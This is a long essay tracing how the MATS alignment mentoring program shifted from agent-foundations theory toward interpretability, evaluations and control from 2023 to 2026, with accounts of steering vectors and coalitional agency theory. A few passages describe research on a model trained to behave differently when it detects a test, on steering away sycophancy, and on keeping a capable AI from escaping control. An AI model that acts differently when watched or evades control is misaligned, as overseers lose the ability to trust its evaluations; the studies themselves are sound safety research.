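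MIRI set up a team to study the technical side of regulation, such as the limits of AI companies' own safety policies. Stewart (2024) announced this technical governance team in *April 2024 Newsletter*, when its only members were Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, both MATS alumni. The previous September, Barnett had wondered whether the technical problem was too hard and he should do "communications and politics" instead. Kidd said he would have been excited for the earlier research to continue at MIRI, but he was also excited about the new team.

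MIRI also had a longer-standing Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant. In June 2024, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and continue its work independently. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with separate funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

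MIRI wasn't short of money, but it had chosen to spend it on other things. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and planned to spend more in 2025 than in 2024.

MIRI dates its turn towards policy to 2023, which fits when Soares and Hebbar stopped mentoring for MATS. Soares's reluctance to mentor may have been enough to make him stop. After June 2024, a scholar who wanted to continue in agent foundations could no longer expect to do so at MIRI, as Larsen had.

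### Shard theory and the maze experiments

Turner, who had developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, stayed at MATS. The theory builds on his 2022 argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't necessarily make a system want reward. In one of his and Pope's examples, a baby who happens to taste juice becomes more likely to repeat what it was doing and thinking just beforehand. Over time it develops a "juice shard", a drive that influences its decisions mainly when juice seems to be within reach. Other rewards produce other shards, and together these make up the person's values.

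If AI training works similarly, designers might be able to give an AI some good drives that influence its decisions, without specifying a single goal exactly. But those drives might not survive if the AI began to reflect on itself. Kwa, whose team at MIRI repeatedly encountered this problem, worried that a reflecting agent could rewrite all its concepts or let some of its parts take over the rest.

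Turner, Mini, Grietzer and others looked for several such drives in one small network, which other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was near the point where the two routes split.

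They then edited the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, while it ran. By changing just one of the 32,768 activations in a layer about halfway through the network, they could often draw the mouse towards a place they had chosen.

They also ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" in a later run, the mouse behaved roughly as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had little effect, so it didn't simply control how strongly the mouse pursued cheese.

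These results fit shard theory, because the network had more than one goal and the experimenters could weaken one without removing the other. But the cheese and the corner had always been close together in training, so the network never had to learn to go to one rather than the other. Someone unfamiliar with shard theory might also have predicted that it would learn both goals to some degree.

### Steering vectors

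Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used the same method on a language model in *Activation Addition* (2023). They ran GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the words "Love" and "Hate" and recorded its activations at an early layer. When the model later continued another piece of text, they replaced its activations h at the start of the text with

h + 5(h_Love − h_Hate).

The added term is a steering vector. Given the opening "I hate you because", the altered model could go on to declare affection. The method required two extra runs of the model and no further training.

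Hubinger's stream took up the method in summer 2023. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, one of his scholars, Nina Panickssery, wrote *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* as a result of the program, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a conference on language processing. Panickssery and her co-authors, who included Hubinger and Turner, replaced the two words with many pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. One answer in each pair showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other did not. They averaged the differences in activations to remove much of what was specific to any one pair. With the resulting vectors, they could strengthen or weaken seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

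Researchers can use steering vectors without any view about what values are, so this work no longer depended on shard theory. The departures of Soares and Hebbar are obvious from the list of mentors, but Turner was still on it, so anyone who classified him by shard theory would miss the change in what his stream did.

Later researchers found steering vectors less reliable than the early results suggested. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied greatly between inputs and often went in the wrong direction. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that asking Google's Gemma 2 models for the desired output in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods they tested.

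Turner had a similar experience at Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues trained steering vectors that raised the scores of early Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025) reports that prompting worked much better on the next version. The vectors no longer beat prompting, so the team ended the project.

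Steering may be more useful when a model has reason to distrust its prompt. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. With a steering vector, they could make it act as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test.

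## 2023 to early 2024: interpretability and evaluations become the core

Alex Turner's move to experiments was typical of MATS in 2023. The program's *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket et al., 2023) reports that a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. Some projects fell into more than one category, so the two fields accounted for at most 53% of projects. The retrospective gives no figure for agent theory.

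### Summer 2023: twelve agendas

The cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. Ten of the mentors had returned from the winter, including the agent theorists John Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar. None of the five new mentors was an agent theorist, so agent theory had two mentors, down from seven on the winter roster. The staff listed twelve research agendas, which the table groups as it does the winter mentors.

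| Closest field | Agendas, summer 2023 |
|---|---|
| Agent theory | Agent foundations; consequentialist cognition and deep constraints |
| Borderline | Deceptive AI; multipolar AI safety; shard theory |
| Mainly machine-learning systems | Aligning language models; cyborgism; evaluating dangerous capabilities; interdisciplinary AI safety; mechanistic interpretability; power-seeking in language models; understanding AI hacking |

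The staff don't say which mentor had which agenda, but some matches are easy to guess. Wentworth is the obvious match for agent foundations, and "consequentialist cognition" fits Hebbar's work on sharp left turns. The three borderline agendas fit Evan Hubinger, Jesse Clifton and Turner. The last row includes some work outside conventional machine learning, such as cyborgism, the use of language models to extend a human researcher's thinking. Cyborgism was at least as speculative as some of the theory.

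The list of returning mentors includes Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who was not on the winter roster SERI had announced. He may have replaced Richard Ngo that winter, since Ngo had no scholars in the research phase. If so, the winter cohort was slightly less theoretical than the announced one.

Sixty scholars among 15 mentors is an average of four each. Only Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, has a published figure. According to MATS's call for the next cohort, he trained 19 people and took nine into the research phase, which leaves an average of 3.6 for the other 14 mentors. If Wentworth and Hebbar each took that average, they had about seven scholars between them, or 12% of the cohort. This is only a guess, and either could have been the mentor who took nobody that summer.

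The staff quote three of the mentors' application questions. One mentor asked applicants to spend a few hours writing a set of questions that language models would probably answer in a friendly but incorrect way, then to test how the results changed with model size. Another asked for about ten hours of research on a small problem in mechanistic interpretability. The third question was whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer" is a "True Name" for a generally powerful intelligence. Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical definition that captures a concept so well that it stays accurate even when someone optimises hard for it. Applicants who answer either of the first two questions get data and can find out within a day that an idea was wrong, while the third can only be answered with an argument.

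### The dispute about feedback loops

LessWrong readers of the retrospective argued about whether MATS was favouring the first kind of work too much. One thought the project shares partly confirmed a worry that MATS was "Goodharting" by focusing too much on projects with clear feedback loops and easily judged results, and neglecting more speculative agendas. The term comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. An evaluation can produce a result in weeks, but a theorist may not know for years whether a definition is useful. If MATS judged itself by each cohort's visible results, it would drift away from theory even if theory were worth more.

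Ryan Kidd disagreed. He wrote that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment", so most of its research should be of that kind. He thought projects that frequently "touch reality" often had the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative agendas mainly for their "exploration value", because they might help the field find a new paradigm, and as a hedge in case the main approaches failed. He pointed out that the summer cohort had included agent foundations, cyborgism and simulator theory, which treats a language model as simulating the characters it writes.

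In 2022, SERI had defended its breadth by arguing that alignment research had no agreed approach. Kidd still argued for hedging, but now as protection in case a default approach failed. On his account, agent theory deserves some places in each cohort, but not more as MATS grows, unless experiments on current models start to look less promising.

Another reader thought a third and a fifth didn't seem that high, and asked the critic what shares to expect without Goodharting. The critic was unsure but suggested half as much or less, especially for evaluations. That would cut interpretability and evaluations from about 53% of projects to 27% at most. The critic also asked whether more than half of an ideal portfolio should go to these two fields. Neither side had a way to calculate the right share. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different views of how far results on current models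 would apply to later ones, which the project tallies can't settle.

Kidd gave two further reasons for the mix. He said funders' preferences "somewhat conditioned" MATS's choice of mentors. The staff largely agreed with those preferences, he said, but he was looking for other funders so that MATS could make more speculative bets. He also said MATS had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor, despite a broad call.

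If this is right, agent theory's share fell mostly because so few agent theorists offered to mentor, rather than because staff turned them down. Even if both of the rejected mentors had been agent theorists, accepting them would have brought the total to only four out of 17 mentors (24%), compared with 41% on the winter roster. MATS could still have influenced who applied. Some theorists may have expected a refusal or never heard about the call, and Kidd accepted that MATS could perhaps improve its outreach.

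The way MATS assessed its scholars gives some support to the critic's worry. At the end of the summer, 75% of scholars regarded their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than named any other obstacle. The project in each scholar's research plan had to meet the "SMART" criteria (usually specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). Rocket and colleagues report that alumni marked the winter plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for describing a risk from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for planned activities and outputs. Rocket and colleagues also thought that fewer winter scholars were "pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", which they evidently considered an improvement.

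A theorist can write a SMART plan to prove a particular theorem, but it is hard to set a deadline for a goal like "become less confused." Nate Soares's team at MIRI, for example, had spent most of a year trying to find out which problems were worth stating.

The pressure to produce results varied between streams, though. Some mentors told their scholars to worry less about output and to change direction often, to develop better judgement. The staff also expected MATS to have more impact through its scholars' later careers than through their research in the program. On that view, MATS had a reason to support theory projects that were likely to fail, as long as the scholars learned enough from them.

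### Six criteria for mentors

For winter 2023–24, prospective mentors filled in a form and the MATS executive team reviewed it. Rocket and colleagues give the six main things the team considered:

1. How much the research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, at the margin.
2. What experts the team trusted thought of the person and the agenda.
3. How much exploration value the agenda had, including whether it could start a new paradigm if the field needed one.
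4. How much experience the person had of research and mentoring.
5. What the person would do without support from MATS.
6. How supporting the stream would affect ideas and talent in the rest of the field.

The summer's list had only five items, and the second, the opinion of trusted experts, was new. The team had presumably asked for such opinions before, but now listed them as a separate consideration.

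Agent theory should do well on exploration value and on the fifth criterion. The staff thought MATS would add less for a mentor who could already find students through a university, and few university departments teach agent foundations. People disagree about how well it does on the first two criteria, and by this time even Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about agent foundations. The staff don't say how much weight they gave each criterion, so an outsider can't work out how they would have ranked any particular theorist.

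The sixth criterion was a reason to limit any one kind of research. The staff estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of 60 equalled 12% of the field, and they worried that choosing too many similar mentors could steer the field by accident. They also recognised that a mentor's value depends on who else is mentoring, since a fifth stream on a subject may add less than the first.

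MATS simplified its planning by concentrating on the next cohort. It was unlikely to save much money for a later program when it could admit another good scholar right away. This made sense while MATS was turning away talented applicants, but it also made the program less likely to hold places open while it looked for more theorists.

### Slots, stipends and coding tests

MATS was short of money for both cohorts. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grantors paid for much of the summer cohort. Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and many donors on the charitable funding website Manifund contributed to the winter cohort. MATS also asked for donations in its call for applicants.

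The staff also cut the scholars' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, after a survey in which alumni said they would have come for an average of $13.50 an hour. The savings paid for about 18 of the 63 scholars in the winter cohort.

The staff still gave most mentors fewer slots than they wanted, although two mentors got more scholars than the maximum they had asked for. Since MATS accepted nearly everyone who offered to mentor in 2023 but limited the size of most streams, a field's share of scholars is better evidence of the staff's priorities than its share of mentors. But a stream could also be small because its mentor wanted only one or two scholars or found few good applicants.

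Nanda's stream was the largest with a published size. He accepted 30 people for a month of online training before the winter, and ten of them went on to the research phase, making up 16% of the whole cohort. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing they couldn't continue. The trainees learned the main techniques of mechanistic interpretability, then did a two-week research sprint in pairs. MATS therefore introduced many more people to interpretability that winter than its count of scholars shows. A year earlier, Wentworth had run a similar course in agent theory. In winter 2023–24, only Nanda's stream had a training phase, and the other scholars joined discussion groups on AI strategy instead.

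The staff had also found that testing applicants' programming skills took too much of mentors' time. For the winter, at the suggestion of Ethan Perez, a summer mentor, they hired the testing company CodeSignal to assess applicants to the more experimental streams. The tests covered general programming rather than machine learning. MATS could afford them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one.

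Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But mentors didn't always choose the best programmers. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect score, and later said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

Agent theorists had little use for such a test. Vanessa Kosoy set applicants mathematical problems, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, who worked on provable safety, asked them for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (one that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance). Someone who knows the subject has to mark answers like these. For summer 2024, MATS bought enough tests to screen everyone who applied to mentors requiring engineering experience. This made large experimental streams easier to run but didn't help theory streams, though nobody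 has shown that it changed the mix of research.

### Winter 2023–24: the scholars and the talks

Agent foundations nearly disappeared from the winter cohort. MATS's call for applications, which opened on 20 October 2023, listed 17 mentors, none of them clearly an agent theorist. The final list of 23 dropped three of those and added nine, including Kosoy and Caspar Oesterheld, whose work on forecasting uses the methods of agent theory.

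Kidd broke down the cohort by research area in the comments on Rocket and colleagues' May 2024 retrospective. Of the 63 scholars, 44% worked on interpretability (about 28 people), 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations (about five people) and 3% on formal verification (about two). He didn't say what the remaining 10% were doing, but some of them probably worked on cooperative AI, which was one of the cohort's ten agendas. He called this "our most empirical research dominated cohort" up to then.

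The retrospective gives a higher figure for interpretability, 52%, but this is the share of talks at the closing symposium that "featured" it. Interpretability filled the whole first day. The staff don't explain the difference between the two figures, which could have arisen in at least two ways. First, some scholars worked together and others may not have presented. For example, if 28 interpretability scholars each gave a talk and the other 35 scholars gave 26 talks between them, interpretability would have 52% of the talks. Second, a scholar who looked inside a model to detect lying might count under oversight in Kidd's breakdown and still give a talk that featured interpretability. The 44% is the better measure of how MATS divided its places.

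Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37% of the winter talks, up from a fifth of the summer projects. The staff took both figures from the symposium, and the rise is too large to be explained by classification alone. Evaluations seem to have fallen from a third of summer projects to 18% of winter scholars. That comparison is less reliable because a summer project could count in more than one category. But several mentors known for testing models, such as Owain Evans and Dan Hendrycks, did not return, so at least some of the fall was probably real.

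### The plan for summer 2024

The staff decided they had too much mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would reduce its share in the next cohort and increase those of evaluations, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check) and control. They also planned to add AI governance mentors and set up an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors, but did not mention adding more agent theory.

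Kidd gave more specific targets in the comments, with figures for three fields. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting those three.

| Share of scholars | Winter 2023–24 | Plan for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Everything else, including agent foundations | 21% | 21% |

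MATS planned to increase the share of oversight and control by ten percentage points, nearly all of them taken from interpretability. It planned to keep the share of evaluations about the same, despite the aim stated in the retrospective of increasing it. Kidd said the targets reflected the available mentors as well as the staff's priorities, which may be why the target for evaluations didn't match that aim.

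One reader asked whether the change would affect summer 2024, since the new list still had many interpretability mentors. A mentor counted 11 out of 39 (28%), compared with about eight out of 23 (35%) in the winter. Nanda replied that it was better to count scholars, and interpretability's share of scholars was higher than its share of mentors in both cohorts.

Agent theory had no obvious room to grow under the plan. Its places had to come from the 21% for everything else, and some of those would soon go to governance. MATS approached seven potential governance mentors for summer 2023, but only one was interested, and it had little success again that winter. For the two cohorts of 2024, it contacted 25 researchers and received seven more offers. Kidd counted four governance mentors for summer 2024, or six including two who worked mainly on value alignment. He didn't describe a similar search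 for agent theorists, but he was answering a question about governance and might not have mentioned one.

MATS was about to grow from 63 scholars to about 90, so even if the share of agent theorists stayed at 8%, their number could rise from five in the winter to about seven.

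## Mid-2024 to 2026: theory as one track in a larger program

### Summer 2024

MATS called its 40 mentors for summer 2024 the broadest selection in its history. Its summary of the cohort's research, repeated in participant profiles such as *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, mentions mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and governance, but not agent foundations.

Rapoport's own project was agent theory, though. According to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, he came with a PhD in geometric group theory and worked on natural latents under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, using computational tests and category theory, the study of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Natural latents were John Wentworth's subject, but this stream took them up about a year after he had stopped mentoring.

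A second scholar, Matthew Farr, worked with Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory. According to MATS's *Matthew Farr*, he studied "substrate-flexible risk" and its implications for interpretability. Roughly, the worry is that a dangerous process might not be tied to the particular network that researchers are inspecting.

None of these three mentors was on the list MATS announced for the summer, so a count of agent theorists based on that list would be too low. The two profiles show that the cohort had at least two scholars in agent theory, but MATS gave no total.

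Applicants still had to persuade mentors one at a time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes spending 31 hours on applying, with nine interviews in one week in May, and suggests that most people would have spent less.

### How advisors chose the mentors

MATS had earlier had room for nearly everyone who offered to mentor, but by winter 2024–25 it no longer did, so it asked outside experts to rate the prospective mentors. It listed about 100 possible experts, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. The 12 came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

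Most advisors worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations, and five on governance or security. Only three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations, and just one of them worked on agent foundations.

Advisors scored applicants from 1 to 10, concentrating on the fields they knew. They also said how many scholars each applicant should have and reported their confidence and any conflict of interest. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some people between 5 and 7 who would make the research more diverse, partly to counter any bias in its choice of advisors. It paid special attention to specialists' scores in neglected fields.

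At least three advisors rated every applicant except one who applied late. With a single specialist on the panel, an applicant in agent foundations would normally have had at least two ratings from advisors in other fields. Suppose the specialist gave a 9 and the other two gave a 6 and a 5. The average is about 6.7, so the applicant would get in only if MATS used the discretion its rules allowed. An interpretability researcher with the same support from specialists could expect to pass on the average alone.

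| Track, winter 2024–25 | Prospective mentors | Accepted mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |

MATS accepted 40% of the prospective mentors in agency, compared with 44% overall and 29% in interpretability, so the advisors evidently did not particularly dislike the agency track. But nine people who offered to mentor in agency did not become mentors, so a shortage of volunteers no longer fully explains the track's size. MATS hasn't named the nine, who could have been agent theorists or people who worked on learning from human feedback.

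Readers on LessWrong asked for the advisors' names too. One argued that totals by field gave outsiders too little information to check MATS's "chain of trust". MATS replied that anonymity helped advisors be honest, as in peer review, but it later named ten of the twelve. The other two had asked not to be named. Five of the ten, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, were also on that winter's list of mentors. MATS did not count their ratings of themselves.

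For summer 2025, MATS kept those ten on the panel and named five more. Three of the five had a background in theory: Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has worked on agent foundations. This made it more likely that someone on the panel could judge a prospective theory mentor's work. That summer, 115 people offered to mentor, and MATS had 57 mentors.

### What the agency track contained

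The agency track of winter 2024–25 covered cooperative AI, agent foundations, value learning and shard theory. Its six mentors ran four streams, only one of which was clearly agent theory. MATS's *AI Agency* page, online in December 2024, describes the mentors' plans.

Michael Cohen of UC Berkeley ran that stream. He was looking for what he calls solutions-in-theory to the problem of controlling an AI that is better than people at long-term planning. The AI has to stay open to feedback about its objectives and have no reason to escape human control. The design must be fully defined and can't require anything impossible of the people operating it. It may use programs that would take far too long to run, as long as the only remaining work is to make them practical. This approach is familiar in agent theory, since Marcus Hutter's AIXI is also fully defined and impossible to run.

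Andreea Bobu of MIT and Andi Peng of Anthropic studied how an AI can learn what people want. People get tired of answering questions, so one of Bobu and Peng's ideas was to learn more from each answer. A person who says "I prefer A to B because A has less political content" reveals more than one who only picks A. They wanted scholars with experience in machine learning and, preferably, in experiments with human subjects.

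Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington is harder to classify. He proposed research on what makes one agent more powerful than another, and on how an AI could expand people's autonomy instead of solving every problem for them. Both topics require a mathematical definition of a vague concept, which is typical of agent theory. He also wanted language models to play games by writing short programs that could read each other's code. But he told applicants that all of his work was "computational and empirical".

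Alex Turner and Alex Cloud ran the shard theory stream, which was mainly looking for new techniques. One was gradient routing, a way to train a network so that a chosen ability ends up in a known part of it. They suggested that a "theory-minded" scholar might help give shard theory a firmer mathematical basis, but they still asked for experience with machine-learning projects.

The agency track had ten scholars in winter 2024–25, while about five had worked on agent foundations the previous winter. The number rose because MATS was now counting other kinds of work under a broader name. Vanessa Kosoy and Oesterheld, the two mentors from the previous winter whose methods were closest to agent theory, were not on the new mentor list. If the ten scholars were spread evenly over the four streams, Cohen had two or three of them.

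A broad track label can also hide a decline in agent theory. If Cohen had left and Bobu had taken his scholars, the track would still have had ten scholars but no clear agent theory. Following agent theory from one cohort to the next therefore requires looking at what each stream did.

### Summer 2025

In its announcement for summer 2025, MATS (2025) named ten organisations that mentors came from, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. None of the ten specialised in agent foundations. The cohort's agent theorists mostly worked with individual researchers.

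MATS (2025) published short abstracts of the projects when the cohort ended in August. Nine of the 98 scholars (about 9%) each presented their own poster under "Agency". One of them, Manfred Diaz, also gave the only agency talk among the ten MATS selected for the symposium.

Four of the nine posters were agent theory on a fairly generous reading. Richard Ngo supervised Su Lee and Sandy Tanwisuth, and Michael Dennis supervised Diaz and Tom Ringstrom. Charlie Westphal's poster was also theoretical, but it was about how neural networks generalise. The remaining four were about language models. One scholar took a question from decision theory but studied it with an evaluation, which tested how well isolated models could predict each other. Such predictions might one day let AI systems cooperate without communicating.

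In winter 2024–25, MATS classified scholars by their mentor's track, but by summer 2025 it seems to have classified them by project. That summer, Francis Rhys Ward had one scholar under agency and another under evaluations, and Ethan Perez, an oversight mentor the previous winter, supervised an agency poster on groups of coding agents. The fall from ten agency scholars to nine is therefore weak evidence of any change in the amount of theory.

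### Ngo's stream and coalitional agency

Ngo had worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI, and by 2025 he was an independent researcher. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he wanted scholars to help him build a theory of coalitional agency. He warned that the work would be "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory", and would mainly suit people with strong mathematical backgrounds who had found his earlier writing interesting.

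Coalitional agency treats an agent as a coalition of subagents with goals of their own. A person might have drives to eat, sleep and play, for example, and the person's behaviour would result from some bargain among them. Ngo wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning the same principles should apply to a drive within a person, the person, and a company or country.

Expected utility theory isn't scale-free in this sense. It describes what an agent with one utility function should choose, but it doesn't explain how several agents with different utility functions become one larger agent, which may not even have a utility function.

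To see why, suppose a person's drives to sleep and to play form a coalition that must choose how to spend one evening. If the person sleeps, the first drive gets 1 and the second gets 0, and if the person plays, the scores are reversed. The coalition chooses whatever maximises the product of the two drives' expected scores, which is a common rule for fair bargaining. Sleeping scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does playing. Flipping a coin gives each drive an expected 0.5, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the coalition prefers it to either option. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it values a coin flip between two equally good options exactly as much as either one. The coalition's preference violates the independence axiom.

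One reader objected that such a coalition would be unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. The whole agent would then maximise the leader's utility, as the usual theory assumes. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very inefficient. For example, if going out early and coming home by ten would give each drive a utility of 0.8, both would prefer that compromise to an even chance of getting everything. He also compared coalitions to countries, which often fall into dictatorship, though he thinks those that avoid it tend to overtake those that don't.

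Ngo is right that the random leader is wasteful. But an ordinary agent that maximised the average of the two drives' scores would choose the same compromise, so efficiency alone doesn't give us a reason to expect minds to be coalitions. He also needs to argue that competition or learning tends to produce bargaining among subagents rather than a single averaged goal.

Another critic cited MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI and can learn various simple games. If it is flexible without obviously being a coalition, then subagents don't seem to be necessary for intelligence. Ngo considers AIXI irrelevant to understanding agency. The critic took this to mean that he rejected AIXI even as a standard of good performance, which is a much stronger claim than that real minds work differently.

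There is also a practical worry that an agent that consults many subagents about every decision will end up doing nothing. The discussion in *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* includes an openly speculative reply, based on introspection, that subagents shut out of decisions may compete to get around the restriction, whereas those with a say may negotiate better compromises.

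Ngo has suggested that the theory could help with older puzzles in agent foundations, such as the one in which an agent takes five dollars instead of ten because of a misleading proof. One subagent could work out what happens if the agent takes the five, and another what happens if it takes the ten. The agent would choose correctly if the two subagents reasoned about each other in the right way. But Ngo has not said what that way is, and so far the suggestion only restates the puzzle in terms of subagents.

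### What the theory has proved

In an abstract for the summer 2025 symposium, Lee proposed mathematical foundations for scale-free agency. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) appeared the following month and seems to come from the same project. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which can stand for both what the agent expects and what it wants. This is much as in active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true. Ngo sees active inference and expected utility theory as the two best existing theories of agency, but thinks neither is good enough.

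The paper combines subagents by logarithmic pooling. If the subagents have distributions P₁, …, Pₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, the whole agent gives outcome x a probability proportional to

P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

This rule gives an outcome a high probability only if no subagent with much weight finds it very unlikely. Suppose a person can have dinner with friends, eat alone, or see friends without eating. Hunger gives these 90%, 7% and 3%, and sociability gives them 90%, 3% and 7%. With equal weights, the pooled agent gives them about 90.8%, 4.6% and 4.6%, so dinner with friends, which both subagents favour, becomes more likely than either made it.

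Both subagents can gain from this. Hunger's score for an outcome can be defined as the logarithm of the probability that hunger gives it. Hunger's expected score is −0.386 under its own distribution and −0.381 under the pooled one, and sociability's scores are the same. Averaging the two distributions would lower both expected scores to −0.403. With only two possible outcomes, the subagents could not both gain, because the pooled probability would lie between theirs and at least one of them would prefer a more extreme one.

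A group is "unanimously compositional" if pooling benefits every member. In a scale-free theory, this property would ideally hold at every level as an agent is split into subagents and those are split again. The paper proves that an agent can be split into any fixed number of subagents, however large. A second theorem extends this to subagents that all differ from one another. This extension matters because the first result can be met trivially with identical copies of the agent, which always pool back into the original.

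The paper leaves the full recursive theory to future work. If an agent benefits from belonging to a group, its subagents may not all benefit from belonging to it too. A full theory would require finding the conditions under which one can construct subagents that do, without knowing in advance what those subagents are.

Such theorems are also hard to apply to real minds, because an agent has endlessly many possible sets of subagents. For example, doubling an agent's weight on dinner alone gives one subagent, and halving it gives another, once each is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. If the two are pooled with equal weights, the changes cancel and the pool is the original agent. The same works with any other outcome and any other factor. A proof that some set exists therefore doesn't show which subagents, if any, are actually inside a person or a neural network.

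### The other theory projects of summer 2025

Tanwisuth, Ngo's other scholar that summer, worked on state abstractions, which group situations together so that an agent doesn't have to consider every detail. These groupings usually discard how confident the agent is in its decision. Suppose an agent values its two actions at 9 and 1 in one situation, and at 5.1 and 5 in another. The first action is better in both, so a simple abstraction might group the two situations together. But if the agent can abstain and leave the decision to a person, it might act in the first situation and abstain in the second.

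Tanwisuth proposed abstractions that keep the margin between the best action and its alternatives. This margin is 8 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second. Wentworth's natural latents keep the information useful for prediction, whereas Tanwisuth wanted to keep what an agent needs in order to know when not to act. The project covered one-shot decisions and was partly a list of open problems.

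Ringstrom's project was about a limitation of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Such agents often compute a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of each action in each state. Suppose one plan is certain to earn 50 and another has a 60% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. The Q-function gives 50 and 60. The agent can't tell from those two numbers how risky each plan is, so it can't decide to avoid plans with a high chance of failure.

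Ringstrom instead proposes storing predictions of where a course of action will lead and when. The agent can then apply different decision rules to the same predictions, such as maximising the average or ruling out any plan with more than a 10% chance of disaster. The predictions can be broken into factors, which is meant to make long-range planning feasible when there are many variables. Kosoy's agents also depart from ordinary expected value, but they always use a particular worst-case rule, whereas Ringstrom wanted the designer to be able to change the rule.

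Diaz studied designers whose immediate preferences conflict with their long-term ones. Such a designer might reward an AI for something they like now but later regret, and training would then make the AI very good at producing it. Diaz modelled these "distal specification errors" and developed methods to detect and correct them early.

### The theory track in 2026

By summer 2026, MATS no longer had an agency track. Longterm Wiki's copy of the MATS page for the summer cohort lists five categories: empirical, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. The autumn cohort, which began on 28 September, has seven tracks, two of them new.

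The theory track aims for lasting conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models. Successful applicants have included mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists on the theoretical side, as well as economic theorists and philosophers who use formal methods. MATS says, however, that an applicant's background matters less than evidence that they can do hard formal work. Fellows have to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or a proof. MATS expects many fellows to keep refining their work afterwards, because theory usually takes longer than experiments.

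The streams within the track have changed quickly. In May 2026, MATS listed seven for the autumn, including singular learning theory, Lee Sharkey's interpretability research, and a stream on improving people's collective intelligence. A later list for the same dates has eight, only three of which were on the first list, perhaps because MATS was still confirming mentors in May. Abram Demski was the only clear agent theorist on the first list, and the later one added Ngo.

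Demski, formerly of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, mentored for MATS in summer and autumn 2026. His stream studies when one learner with limited reasoning power should come to trust another, and under what conditions people can justifiably trust AI. Fellows meet him individually for an hour a week and as a group for two. He describes an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone strong in only one may be a poor fit, since checking proofs takes mathematics and seeing which theorems are worth proving may take philosophy.

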